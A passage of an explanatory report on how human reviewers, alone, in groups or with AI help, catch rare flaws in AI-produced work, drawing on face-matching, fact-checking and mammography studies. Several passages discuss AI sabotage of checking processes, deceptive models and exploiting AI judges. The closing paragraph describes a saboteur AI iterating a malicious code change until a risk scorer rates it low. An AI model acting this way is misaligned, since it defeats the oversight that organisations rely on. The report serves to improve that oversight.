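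The table of criteria gives a rough idea of how much extra work seeding flaws would create. To raise the share of flawed items from 1% to 10%, an organisation would have to add 1,000 seeded flaws to the 10,000 real items. If the reviewer then set their criterion for 10% prevalence, they would catch about 46 of the 100 real flaws instead of 10. They would also raise about 180 false alarms on sound items instead of 5, and they would have 10% more items to check. Raising the share to 50% would take 9,800 seeded flaws, almost doubling the number of items to check.

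These figures assume that reviewers adjust fully to how often they see flaws and can't tell planted bugs from real ones. If planted bugs look different, reviewers may learn to catch those and remain reluctant to flag anything else. Someone also has to remove every planted bug before the code goes into use.

Direct evidence on seeded items is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* proposes them as a way to reduce misses of rare targets in visual search. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that in simulated breast screening, seeded items did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Seeding may therefore be a poor use of money where a second reader is available.

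### A field experiment with 290 annotators

The best evidence on how to design seeded items comes from Epping and colleagues, who ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had to identify blast cells, a cancerous type of white blood cell. Blast cells made up 20% of the images whose labels the platform wanted. The other images, about a third of the total, were seeded, and participants learned the right answer after labelling each one.

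The researchers varied the share of seeded images that showed blast cells and the way participants answered. The share was either 20%, as in the real work, or 50%. Participants either answered yes or no or used a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast cell. The platform randomly assigned its users to the four combinations, and there was no time limit.

When 20% of the seeded images were blast cells, participants missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the real work and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When half the seeded images were blast cells and the real work stayed the same, participants missed fewer blast cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones, and the two error rates were much closer. So feedback can reduce misses if the organisation chooses items that make flaws look common.

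A rough calculation shows how many false alarms this adds. The middle of the reported ranges corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. If sensitivity stayed the same and the two error rates became equal, both would be about 23%. In the 750 images of real work, participants would then catch about 21 more of the 150 blast cells and raise about 64 more false alarms, or about three for each extra catch. At 1% prevalence, the same shift would add far more false alarms for each extra catch, because there would be many more healthy cells for every blast cell.

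Asking for probabilities didn't help much at the level of the individual. Treating any answer above 50% as "blast" produced about the same miss rate as asking for yes or no. (The probabilities became more useful once the researchers averaged several people's answers.)

Epping and colleagues also tried to correct each person's probabilities. They estimated how far the person's stated probabilities on seeded images were from the truth, then adjusted the person's other answers accordingly. When blast cells made up 20% of the seeded images, this correction raised misses to about 60% and cut false alarms to about 3%.

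This apparent failure is roughly what the formula for the criterion predicts. If a probability is correct, flagging everything above 50% maximises accuracy. A person with a d′ of 1.5 who follows this rule at 20% prevalence will miss nearly 60% of the targets. People had been less strict than the formula, and the correction made them follow it closely.

The problem is the 50% cut-off, which an organisation can change. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and reviewers' probabilities are correct, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + k). When a miss is 4 times as bad, reviewers should flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being flawed. When it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance by feel, so an organisation with such high stakes would need a large set of seeded items to find out how accurate its reviewers' low estimates are.

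## Do several reviewers catch more than one?

Pooling several reviewers' separate judgements of the same item into one decision usually makes the decision more accurate. In face matching, pooling often improves accuracy more than selection or training does. But the result depends heavily on how an organisation combines the judgements. If most reviewers miss a certain kind of flaw, a majority vote will miss it even more often than a single reviewer would.

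### Averaging independent judgements

White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, used a computer to form groups from the 300 members of the public who had taken the full Glasgow Face Matching Test alone. Each group was given the answer that most of its members had chosen. Individuals got 89.9% of the pairs right on average, groups of four did better, and groups of 32 got 99.2% right.

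Pooling helped even when everyone in the group was bad at the task. The researchers formed groups from the 47 people who had scored below 83%. Groups of eight or more averaged 85.4%, higher than any of the 47 had scored alone.

Pairs did worse than individuals under this method. White and colleagues blame ties, since two people who disagree have no majority, and they recorded every tie as "same". (That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule should have made pairs better at recognising matches, and they did worse on those too.)

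Ratings on a scale avoid ties. In the last experiment, 30 people took the harder, short version of the test and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each pair was to show the same person. Individuals scored 80.9% (area under the curve), the averaged ratings of two people scored 88.1%, and those of eight people scored 97.1%.

Another 30 people rated how similar the two photos looked. Individuals scored only 72.4%, and averaging the ratings of 29 of them raised the score to 91.7%, so the wording of the question made a large difference. For AI work, this suggests asking reviewers how likely an item is to be flawed rather than how odd it looks.

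Balsdon and colleagues found that pooling also works on the passport-office task of checking lookalikes. Averaging the ratings of three unselected students raised accuracy from 87.3% to 94.1%, a bigger improvement than selection produced. Accuracy reached 96.3% when the three students had done well on the selection tests, so an organisation can benefit from using both methods. Selection had mostly reduced false alarms, but pooling raised hits and reduced false alarms by similar amounts.

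### Why the gain levels off

Pooling works because people make different mistakes. One person is misled by a haircut and another by the lighting, and averaging their ratings partly cancels these errors. Averaging narrows both of the bell curves behind d′ without moving their peaks, so the curves overlap less. If n people are equally able and their errors are unrelated, the group's d′ is √n times one person's.

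In practice, some items mislead nearly everyone. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

group d′ = individual d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The table compares its predictions with the results of White and colleagues' last experiment:

| People averaged | Actual accuracy | Predicted if errors are unrelated | Predicted if r = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
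| 2 | 88.1% | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 97.1% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| 29 | 98.5% | nearly 100% | 98.6% |

This is a rough calculation, since the 30 people weren't equally able, but a correlation of about 0.13 fits the results well. White and colleagues explain that some pairs of different people look more alike to most viewers than some pairs of photos of one person, so adding more viewers doesn't help with those pairs. In their experiment with similarity ratings from 62 people, adding people beyond about ten helped little, and Balsdon and colleagues saw the gains stop at about eight.

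Shared errors limit how much adding reviewers can help. Under the formula, a group's d′ approaches a ceiling of 1/√r times the individual's as the group grows. That ceiling is about 2.8 times when r is 0.13 but only 1.4 times when r is 0.5. At 0.5, a thousand reviewers would do no better than two whose errors were unrelated. Reviewers who took the same course and work from the same checklist could easily have errors that closely related.

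Choosing people who make different errors would therefore help. White and colleagues suspect that groups gain most when their members use different strategies, but Balsdon and colleagues found evidence for a simpler difference, in how readily members say "match". They formed 1,000 teams of three, and some did slightly better than their members' individual scores predicted on both test days. This pattern disappeared when the researchers measured performance with d′, which ignores people's tendency to say "match", so the better teams probably combined people who said "match" too readily with people who were too reluctant. If all the reviewers on a team are reluctant to flag anything, their biases can't offset each other.

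### Pairs who talk and professional teams

People can also pool their judgements by discussing them. In a study by Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020), people who matched faces alone scored 86% (area under the curve), while those who discussed each decision with a partner scored 91%. But averaging the ratings of two people who had never spoken worked just as well. Pairs who talked did about as well as would be expected if they always followed the more accurate partner.

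Nobody has worked out why working with a partner helps. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification* (Noyes, Moreton and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which neither people's confidence, their speed, nor what they said to each other explained the benefit.

Discussion could help more in checking AI work than in matching faces, because a reviewer can often prove they are right, while people who disagree about a face can only point to the same two photos. For example, a reviewer who finds that a program lets accounts with a certain prefix open any file can run it in front of a doubtful colleague.

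Forensic laboratories often decide as a team. On the proficiency test where individual examiners scored 91.0% and super-recognisers 88.0%, 19 laboratories submitted joint answers and scored 97.4%. They had about three people per team on average. There is no record of how they reached their decisions, but averaging alone could explain their success. Averaging the separate answers of two or three experts gave similarly high accuracy, whether they were all examiners, all super-recognisers or a mixture. So the mixture did well, but the two kinds of expert didn't need each other. They tend to agree on which pairs look alike, so they probably share many of their errors. (Combining people with face recognition software, which makes different errors, worked better still.)

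Researchers have since tested professional teams on especially difficult photos. *The effect of facial ageing on forensic facial image comparison* (Sexton, Moreton and colleagues, 2024) used photos taken 10 to 30 years apart. Noyes and colleagues used photos of people in face masks, and chose the 20 hardest pairs from a larger set. Members of the public had got only 51% of these pairs right in a pilot study, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then gave the pairs to 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 untrained people. The professionals had eight weeks and could use their normal procedures, and everyone could answer that the evidence supported neither a match nor a mismatch.

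| | Correct | Wrong | Supported neither conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Individual examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Untrained people | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% |

Teams made just over half as many errors as individual examiners. Noyes and colleagues attribute this to the teams' greater willingness to say that the evidence supported neither conclusion, but that explains only about a third of the difference. The teams' error rate was 7.2 percentage points lower, but they gave the neutral answer only 2.4 points more often. The rest of the difference came from extra correct answers.

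The teams' advantage was clearest on matches, where they were wrong 7.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for individual examiners. On mismatches the error rates were 10.8% and 15.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that teams catch more impostors.

The researchers also didn't assign people to teams at random. Examiners answered alone or in a team according to how their agency normally works, and the agencies that use teams may employ better examiners. Some teams may also have divided the pairs among their members, which would reduce fatigue but wouldn't pool judgments, because only one person would have judged each pair.

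### Asking the same person again

An organisation that has only one suitable reviewer can ask that person to judge each item twice and average the two ratings. In *Wisdom of the inner crowd benefits both face and voice matching*, Kramer, Flanagan and colleagues had 52 volunteers take the short Glasgow test twice in a row. Their accuracy, measured as area under the curve, was 87% the first time and 89% the second, but averaging each person's two ratings raised it to 92%. Averaging the ratings of two different people gave 94%, which was not reliably better than averaging one person's two ratings. The results were similar for 50 people who took the test twice, 12 to 35 days apart.

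In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked people to judge the same pairs of faces three times. Adelaide University's *Checking it twice* (2026) gives the main figures. Participants judged 80 pairs and got around 80% right each time, but they often changed their minds about difficult pairs. Combining two of a person's decisions improved accuracy by around 6%, and combining three by around 8%. Combining decisions from different people improved accuracy more, by about 8.5% for two people and up to 12% for three.

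The difference between one person and several makes sense because combining one person's answers removes momentary errors, such as a lapse of attention, but leaves that person's habits in place. A reviewer who doesn't think of trying a strange account name today probably won't think of it next week either. This may be why Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit when they spread the three attempts over three weeks.

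Adelaide University describes the gain from repeated decisions as comparable to that from specialist training. Repeated decisions might even be more dependable, since Kramer and colleagues mention a later study in which learning to look at ears and facial marks did not improve accuracy.

This method will probably help less in checking AI work, for two reasons. A reviewer is much more likely to remember approving a particular code change than to remember one pair of strangers among 80, and a reviewer who remembers their answer may just repeat it. Second looks also helped Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers very little when mismatches were rare.

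### When a majority makes things worse

The simplest way to pool yes-or-no answers is a majority vote, and for face matching it seems hard to improve on. Kramer and Javorková (2024), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared it with two more complex rules on three tests. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't improve accuracy. Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted, made accuracy considerably worse.

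A majority vote has a serious weakness when reviewers usually miss the flaw. Suppose that three reviewers each catch a flaw with probability p, and that one reviewer's success tells us nothing about another's. All three catch it with probability p³. Exactly two catch it with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the one who misses it. So a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

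If three reviewers work independently and each has a 0.6 probability of catching a flaw, the majority catches it with probability 0.65. If each has a 0.4 probability, the majority's falls to 0.35, and with seven reviewers it falls to 0.29. A majority vote therefore helps only when each reviewer is more likely to catch the flaw than to miss it.

A majority vote among more reviewers can miss more flaws when flaws are rare, because people then need more evidence before they report one. In the experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. The researchers randomly drew one, three, five or seven students' answers for each image and took the majority. At most prevalence rates, larger groups missed fewer cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms. But larger groups missed more cancerous cells at 10%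 prevalence and raised more false alarms at 90%.

An organisation that adds reviewers to catch a rare flaw, and then follows the majority, could therefore end up less safe than it was with one reviewer.

### Correcting the group's probabilities

The field experiment on the DiagnosUs platform suggests that a group misses less when its members' probability estimates are averaged than when they vote yes or no. Epping and colleagues drew nine people's answers for each image in the part of the experiment where 20% of both the real work and the seeded images showed blast cells. The majority vote missed 28% of the blast cells. Flagging images whose average stated probability was above 50% missed fewer.

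The researchers had also corrected each person's probabilities separately, which made individuals miss about 60% of blast cells. When these corrected probabilities were averaged, groups of every size still missed about 55%. When the researchers corrected the group's average as well, misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms rose to only around 3%. With this second correction, larger groups missed fewer blast cells than smaller ones.

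The group's average needed its own correction because a group has more evidence than any of its members. Suppose someone knows that 20% of images show blast cells, which means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After looking at an image, they put the probability at 36%, which means odds of about 0.56. What they saw has multiplied the odds by 2.25. If a second person independently reaches the same answer, the odds should be multiplied by 2.25 again:

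0.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 1.27

Odds of 1.27 correspond to a probability of 56%, but the two answers average 36%, so a 50% cut-off on the average would let the image through. The average was also too low in the experiment, where images with a group average between 29% and 43% showed a blast cell about 75% of the time.

To correct an average p, the researchers used the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

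where f is the corrected probability. The number α stretches or shrinks the differences between averages, and β shifts them all up or down. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the seeded images, whose true answers they knew. To see how this works, take α = 2 and β = 2.25 (invented values). An average of 36% then becomes 75%, while an average of 10% stays at about 10%. The doubtful images move above the cut-off, and the ones that almost everybody considered healthy stay below it.

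When the choice is only whether to flag or accept an image, this has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. With these values, an average of about 25% becomes 50%, so the organisation could skip the formula and flag every image with an average above 25%. It can use the seeded items to decide where to set the cut-off.

### When one flag is enough

The simplest way to lower the cut-off is to investigate an item if any reviewer flags it. A flaw then gets through only if every reviewer misses it, so n reviewers catch it with probability

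1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to false alarms. The table shows what happens if each reviewer catches 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, again assuming that their errors are unrelated:

| | Flaws caught | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.7% | 2.1 |
| Any one of three | 78% | 14% | 1.9 |

Both rules make the group better than one reviewer at telling flawed items from sound ones. They differ mainly in how readily the group flags an item. When reviewers are already reluctant to flag, a majority vote makes the group even more reluctant, so nearly all the benefit is fewer false alarms. Under the one-flag rule, most of the benefit is that the group catches more flaws.

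The one-flag rule can still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 items are flawed, one reviewer would catch 40 flaws and raise about 500 false alarms. Three reviewers under the one-flag rule would catch about 78 flaws and raise about 1,400 false alarms, or roughly 24 more false alarms for each extra flaw caught.

A single reviewer could also catch 78% of the flaws by flagging items much more readily, but would then wrongly flag about 27% of the sound items, or nearly 2,700 of them. Adding the extra reviewers achieves the same hit rate with roughly half as many false alarms.

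### Flaws that nobody sees

All these figures assume that reviewers miss different flaws. In reality some flaws are easy to see and others fool nearly everyone. Suppose that each reviewer still catches 40% of all flaws, but this is an average of 70% for the easier half and 10% for the subtle half:

| | Easier half caught | Subtle half caught | All flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 10% | 40% |
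| Majority of three | 78% | 3% | 41% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% | 62% |

The one-flag rule now catches 62% of the flaws instead of 78%. The majority vote catches less than a third as many subtle flaws as one reviewer would, although the overall figure barely changes. An organisation that compared the two using mostly obvious seeded items could conclude that voting worked well.

Reviewers of AI work can easily miss the same errors. If an agent submits a code change with a fluent explanation and three passed tests, every reviewer sees the same reassuring evidence, and three reviewers who rely on those tests have in effect checked the change only once.

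Shared errors might also explain why studies disagree about whether pooling judgements helps detect AI-generated faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a study by Kramer and Cartledge in which pooling improved detection, and one by Dunn and colleagues in which it gave ordinary people no advantage.

Pooling judgements can help only if individuals do better than chance, and with these faces they often don't. Many people wrongly believe that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face must be real. In Gray and colleagues' experiment, untrained volunteers of ordinary ability had a d′ of −0.49, which is worse than guessing. If their errors were otherwise unrelated, averaging the judgements of three of them would lower d′ to about −0.85. Averaging three trained super-recognisers would raise it from 0.74 to about 1.3. Where people share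 a mistaken idea of what a flaw looks like, an organisation needs to correct it before adding reviewers.

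## Does an AI assistant help the reviewer?

People usually make better decisions with an accurate AI assistant than without one. But when they see the assistant's verdict before they decide, the pair tends to do worse than the AI alone, and people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Combining separate judgements has produced better results, as has using AI to select which cases people should spend time on.

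### Face matching with a computer's verdict

Electronic passport gates compare a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport. An officer watches for errors and deals with anyone the gate rejects. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested a simple version of this arrangement in five experiments. People recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the computer's verdict, "same" or "different", under each pair. They were told to correct the computer whenever they thought it was wrong.

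The verdicts were based on a real face recognition program, which had classified every pair correctly. The researchers reversed some of its verdicts to create algorithms of different accuracy:

| Algorithm | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 75.5% | 97.6% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 76.2% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 76.6% | 92.9% | 84.0% |
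| Accurate, but people not told how accurate | 74.3% | 92.9% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Barely better than chance | 73.9% | 54.8% | 73.6% |

Accurate algorithms raised people's scores by about 7 to 10 points, while control groups that saw no verdicts did not improve. But people with an accurate algorithm always did worse than the algorithm alone. Those in the first row knew that 97.6% of the verdicts were right, but they still got 16.5% of the pairs wrong. The algorithm's errors explain at most 2.4 points of that, so people must have overruled correct verdicts on at least 14% of the pairs.

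They were also poor at spotting wrong verdicts. In the first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 5 points on matches and 15 points on mismatches, though only four pairs had one. Wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy when the algorithm failed only on easy pairs, each of which people working alone had got right at least 89% of the time. The researchers had expected people to notice these errors, do much better with this algorithm and outscore it, but their overall score stayed below the algorithm's.

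But people didn't simply obey the computer. The worst algorithm didn't measurably lower their accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether presenting the advice differently would help. Their three experiments had 247 participants and used a face recognition program that was about 93% accurate and made genuine errors.

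In one experiment, participants read that the program was 95% accurate, 70% accurate, or of unknown accuracy. The program was actually the same each time, and the labels made no reliable difference to how well people did with its help. In another experiment, showing a similarity score next to the program's verdict raised people's accuracy by about one point. The score helped only when the verdict was right, but it made people more certain of their decisions in general.

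Accuracy was lower when the program's verdict was wrong than when it was right, by about 19 points in the first experiment and about 29 points in the third. Part of this gap may be due to the program failing on pairs that were also hard for people. This is less of a concern with Carragher and Hancock's results, because they compared accuracy on the same pairs with and without a verdict.

As a group, Kokje and colleagues' participants never outperformed the program. Some individuals did, including 40 of the 94 people in the first experiment when they had its advice but didn't know its accuracy. But 30 of the 94 also beat it without advice, so many of the 40 may just have been good at matching faces. Kokje and colleagues report that the successful people had already been more accurate without help. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* likewise describes a relatively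 skilled subgroup who did better with an algorithm's help than the algorithm did alone, while the average participant did not. Selecting good reviewers is therefore at least as important when they have an accurate assistant, and may be more important, because people of average ability have little to add.

People rely more on the advice under several conditions. One is time pressure, according to the title of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Another is poor visibility. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that people were swayed more when the faces wore masks. A good track record can also increase reliance. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first saw only correct verdicts and received feedback on their own answers. Afterwards they relied more on the verdicts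 and made more errors when some were wrong. A reviewer with a long queue, complicated code and an assistant that has been right all month is working under all three conditions.

There is less evidence on what happens when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that an algorithm's advice helped people with rare mismatches but could also bias them. Kokje and colleagues set the share of mismatches at 50%, 10% or 5%. People said "same" more readily when mismatches were rare, but their overall accuracy did not reliably change. But each condition had only 40 pairs, so the 5% condition had two mismatches, and only one of those was shown with a wrong verdict. One pair is far too few to show whether people would catch a rare impostor whom the program had accepted.

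### Keeping the two judgements apart

Early research on people and face recognition software collected their judgements separately, so that the software's verdict couldn't sway the person, and then averaged them. Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that this method, called fusion, could be more accurate than either people or algorithms alone.

Fusion also leaves the weighting to a formula, which avoids the problem of people overruling a better judge too often. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment with the 92.9% accurate algorithm, people alone had a d′ of 1.7 and the algorithm had a d′ of 2.9. If their errors were unrelated, the best weighted average of their ratings would have a d′ of

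√(1.7² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.4

People who saw the verdict before answering reached only 2.3.

The real gain from averaging would be smaller than this, because people and software find some of the same pairs difficult. The correlation between people's accuracy and the original program's similarity scores was 0.56 for matches and a weaker −0.27 for mismatches (negative because more similar faces are harder to tell apart). The weaker correlation suggests that a person's independent judgement might add more when the photos show an impostor.

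Averaging isn't always practical, because reducing a reviewer's comments on a code change to one number would lose most of their value. But the reviewer could write down concerns before opening the AI's report. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that deciding before seeing the advice makes people less likely to follow it when it's wrong, although it doesn't seem to improve overall accuracy much.

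### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also accept the AI's judgement when its confidence is high and send only the remaining cases to people. In Kokje and colleagues' study, most of the pairs the program got wrong had similarity scores close to its cut-off between "same" and "different", so the scores could have been used to choose which pairs to check again.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of referral on AI-written text. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked people to check online whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same job, searching the web and judging each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

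The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and individual people about 75.1%. A majority vote among several people raised their figure to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.)

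Referral has a serious gap as a defence against subtle flaws. The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences referred to people. The other 125, more than half, were among sentences where its confidence was high, so nobody would have looked at them. An organisation worried about sabotage would therefore need to send people some high-confidence cases too, perhaps chosen at random.

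### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with cases that were hard for the AI, even though people were already more accurate than it on those cases. They divided people into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's work.

Showing people the AI's search results and quotations from the pages it found, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that reliably improved accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. People who saw this evidence got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy (64.0% with it, 61.5% without help).

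Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, which neither helped nor misled them.

The researchers then collected more answers from people who saw only the evidence. Combining their majority votes with the AI's high-confidence answers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, but many of these people may have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice could explain some of the improvement. In a later round, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and the evidence no longer made a reliable difference. Showing people the verdict and the AI's confidence along with everything else now made them less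 accurate. An organisation therefore can't assume from one test on beginners that an assistant will keep helping.

In the file-access example, an assistant that follows this approach could list every way the program grants access, with the relevant lines of code, and let the reviewer decide whether each one should exist. A message that only said "no security problems found" would be easier to read but probably more dangerous.

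AI help can make people repeat the AI's mistakes, even when people give the final answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including transcripts of AI agents that might be doing something unsafe or deceptive. One group saw up to three possible answers from an AI, in random order, with a short reason for each. For another group, an AI divided each task into smaller questions and suggested answers to many of them.

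| | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| On items the AI got wrong | about 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The second row compares each kind of help with the AI model that provided it. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes.

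The second row matters most for sabotage. Suppose an AI checker catches 80 of 100 flaws. A reviewer who catches 37% of the other 20 will find about seven more. If the checker's help lowers that rate to 21%, the reviewer will find only about four. The reviewer's overall accuracy could stay the same or rise, so an organisation would notice the loss only if it separately measured how many of the AI's missed flaws the reviewer caught.

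### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Giving people more time to check an AI's answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may look mainly for evidence that it is right. This would be an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this tendency affects people who check AI answers. The study used difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants knew much about these subjects, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

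In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with a chatbot and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's original answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This half did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong, but their overall improvement was not reliably larger.

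In 72 conversations, people gave the right answer despite the AI's original error. In 40 of these, they caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

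In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw the AI's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. This group got 73% right and the others got 74%, so the list didn't help. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

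After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among people who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that each claim people confirmed made them more confident in the AI's conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one may become more convinced without testing the step that is wrong.

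Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered talented people's scores, but the result is a reason to test how well reviewers work alone before giving them an assistant.

### Knowing something the machine doesn't

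These results seem to conflict with an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a chatbot did better on hard questions than people or the chatbot did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the chatbot. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly.

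They propose that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy can do better than either the person or the chatbot alone if each knows things the other doesn't, but it requires no skill at spotting a bad argument. It will help less as models learn more of what people know. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. It also doesn't explain why people with the chatbot did better on questions about long reading passages too.

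Local knowledge may give reviewers an advantage over AI for longer than general knowledge does. A council employee who knew which posts in Wellington were vacant could have questioned the figure of 330 excess staff without being better at arithmetic than an AI. An organisation should therefore consider what a reviewer knows about the work, and what they can find out that the AI can't, as well as how carefully they read.

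Shi and colleagues estimated how much people could add if an organisation always knew whom to believe. Majority votes among three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0%. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, while people's errors had a correlation of only about 0.41 with the models' errors. A person could therefore add more to one of these models than the other model could.

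But nobody has found a reliable way to achieve most of that gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tests, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with AI. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Referral had worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI's confidence closely tracked its accuracy and people did better where that confidence was low. In the newer study, confidence was a weaker guide to which answers were wrong.

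The potential gain also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tests on which both people and AI made many mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgements improved on AI alone by 0.4 points.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be necessary even if AI becomes the better judge on average. An AI model in training might learn to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge, and fooling a person as well would be harder. A capable model might also sabotage the checking process, and organisations have far more experience of guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. But both arguments depend on people making their own judgements, so a reviewer who mostly repeats the assistant's verdict offers little protection against either problem.

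### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together when targets are rare comes from breast screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, and screening detected 73.8% of the cancers. With AI, it detected 80.5% without increasing false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

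The percentages count any cancer diagnosed between screenings as one the screening missed. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that screening with AI found nearly 30% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, so patients may benefit less than the detection rates suggest.

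The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This concentrated attention where cancer was most likely, but a radiologist still judged every image. Jain and colleagues' method lacks that safeguard, because nobody checks the AI's high-confidence answers.

The radiologists could see the software's scores and marks, so a person and an AI can work well together even when their judgements aren't fully separate. But radiologists are trained specialists, and may be better than online volunteers at rejecting bad advice. The trial also compared radiologists with and without AI, but didn't test the software alone. We therefore can't tell whether the radiologists did better than the AI would have done by itself, which people in the face-matching experiments failed to do.

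A software company could copy the design by having an AI score every code change for risk, one person read each change and a second person read the riskiest ones. This should work best for ordinary bugs, because a saboteur could adapt to the software in a way that tumours can't, by testing versions of a malicious change until one got a low score. Only one person would then review that change, and the low score would give them reason to expect it to be safe.

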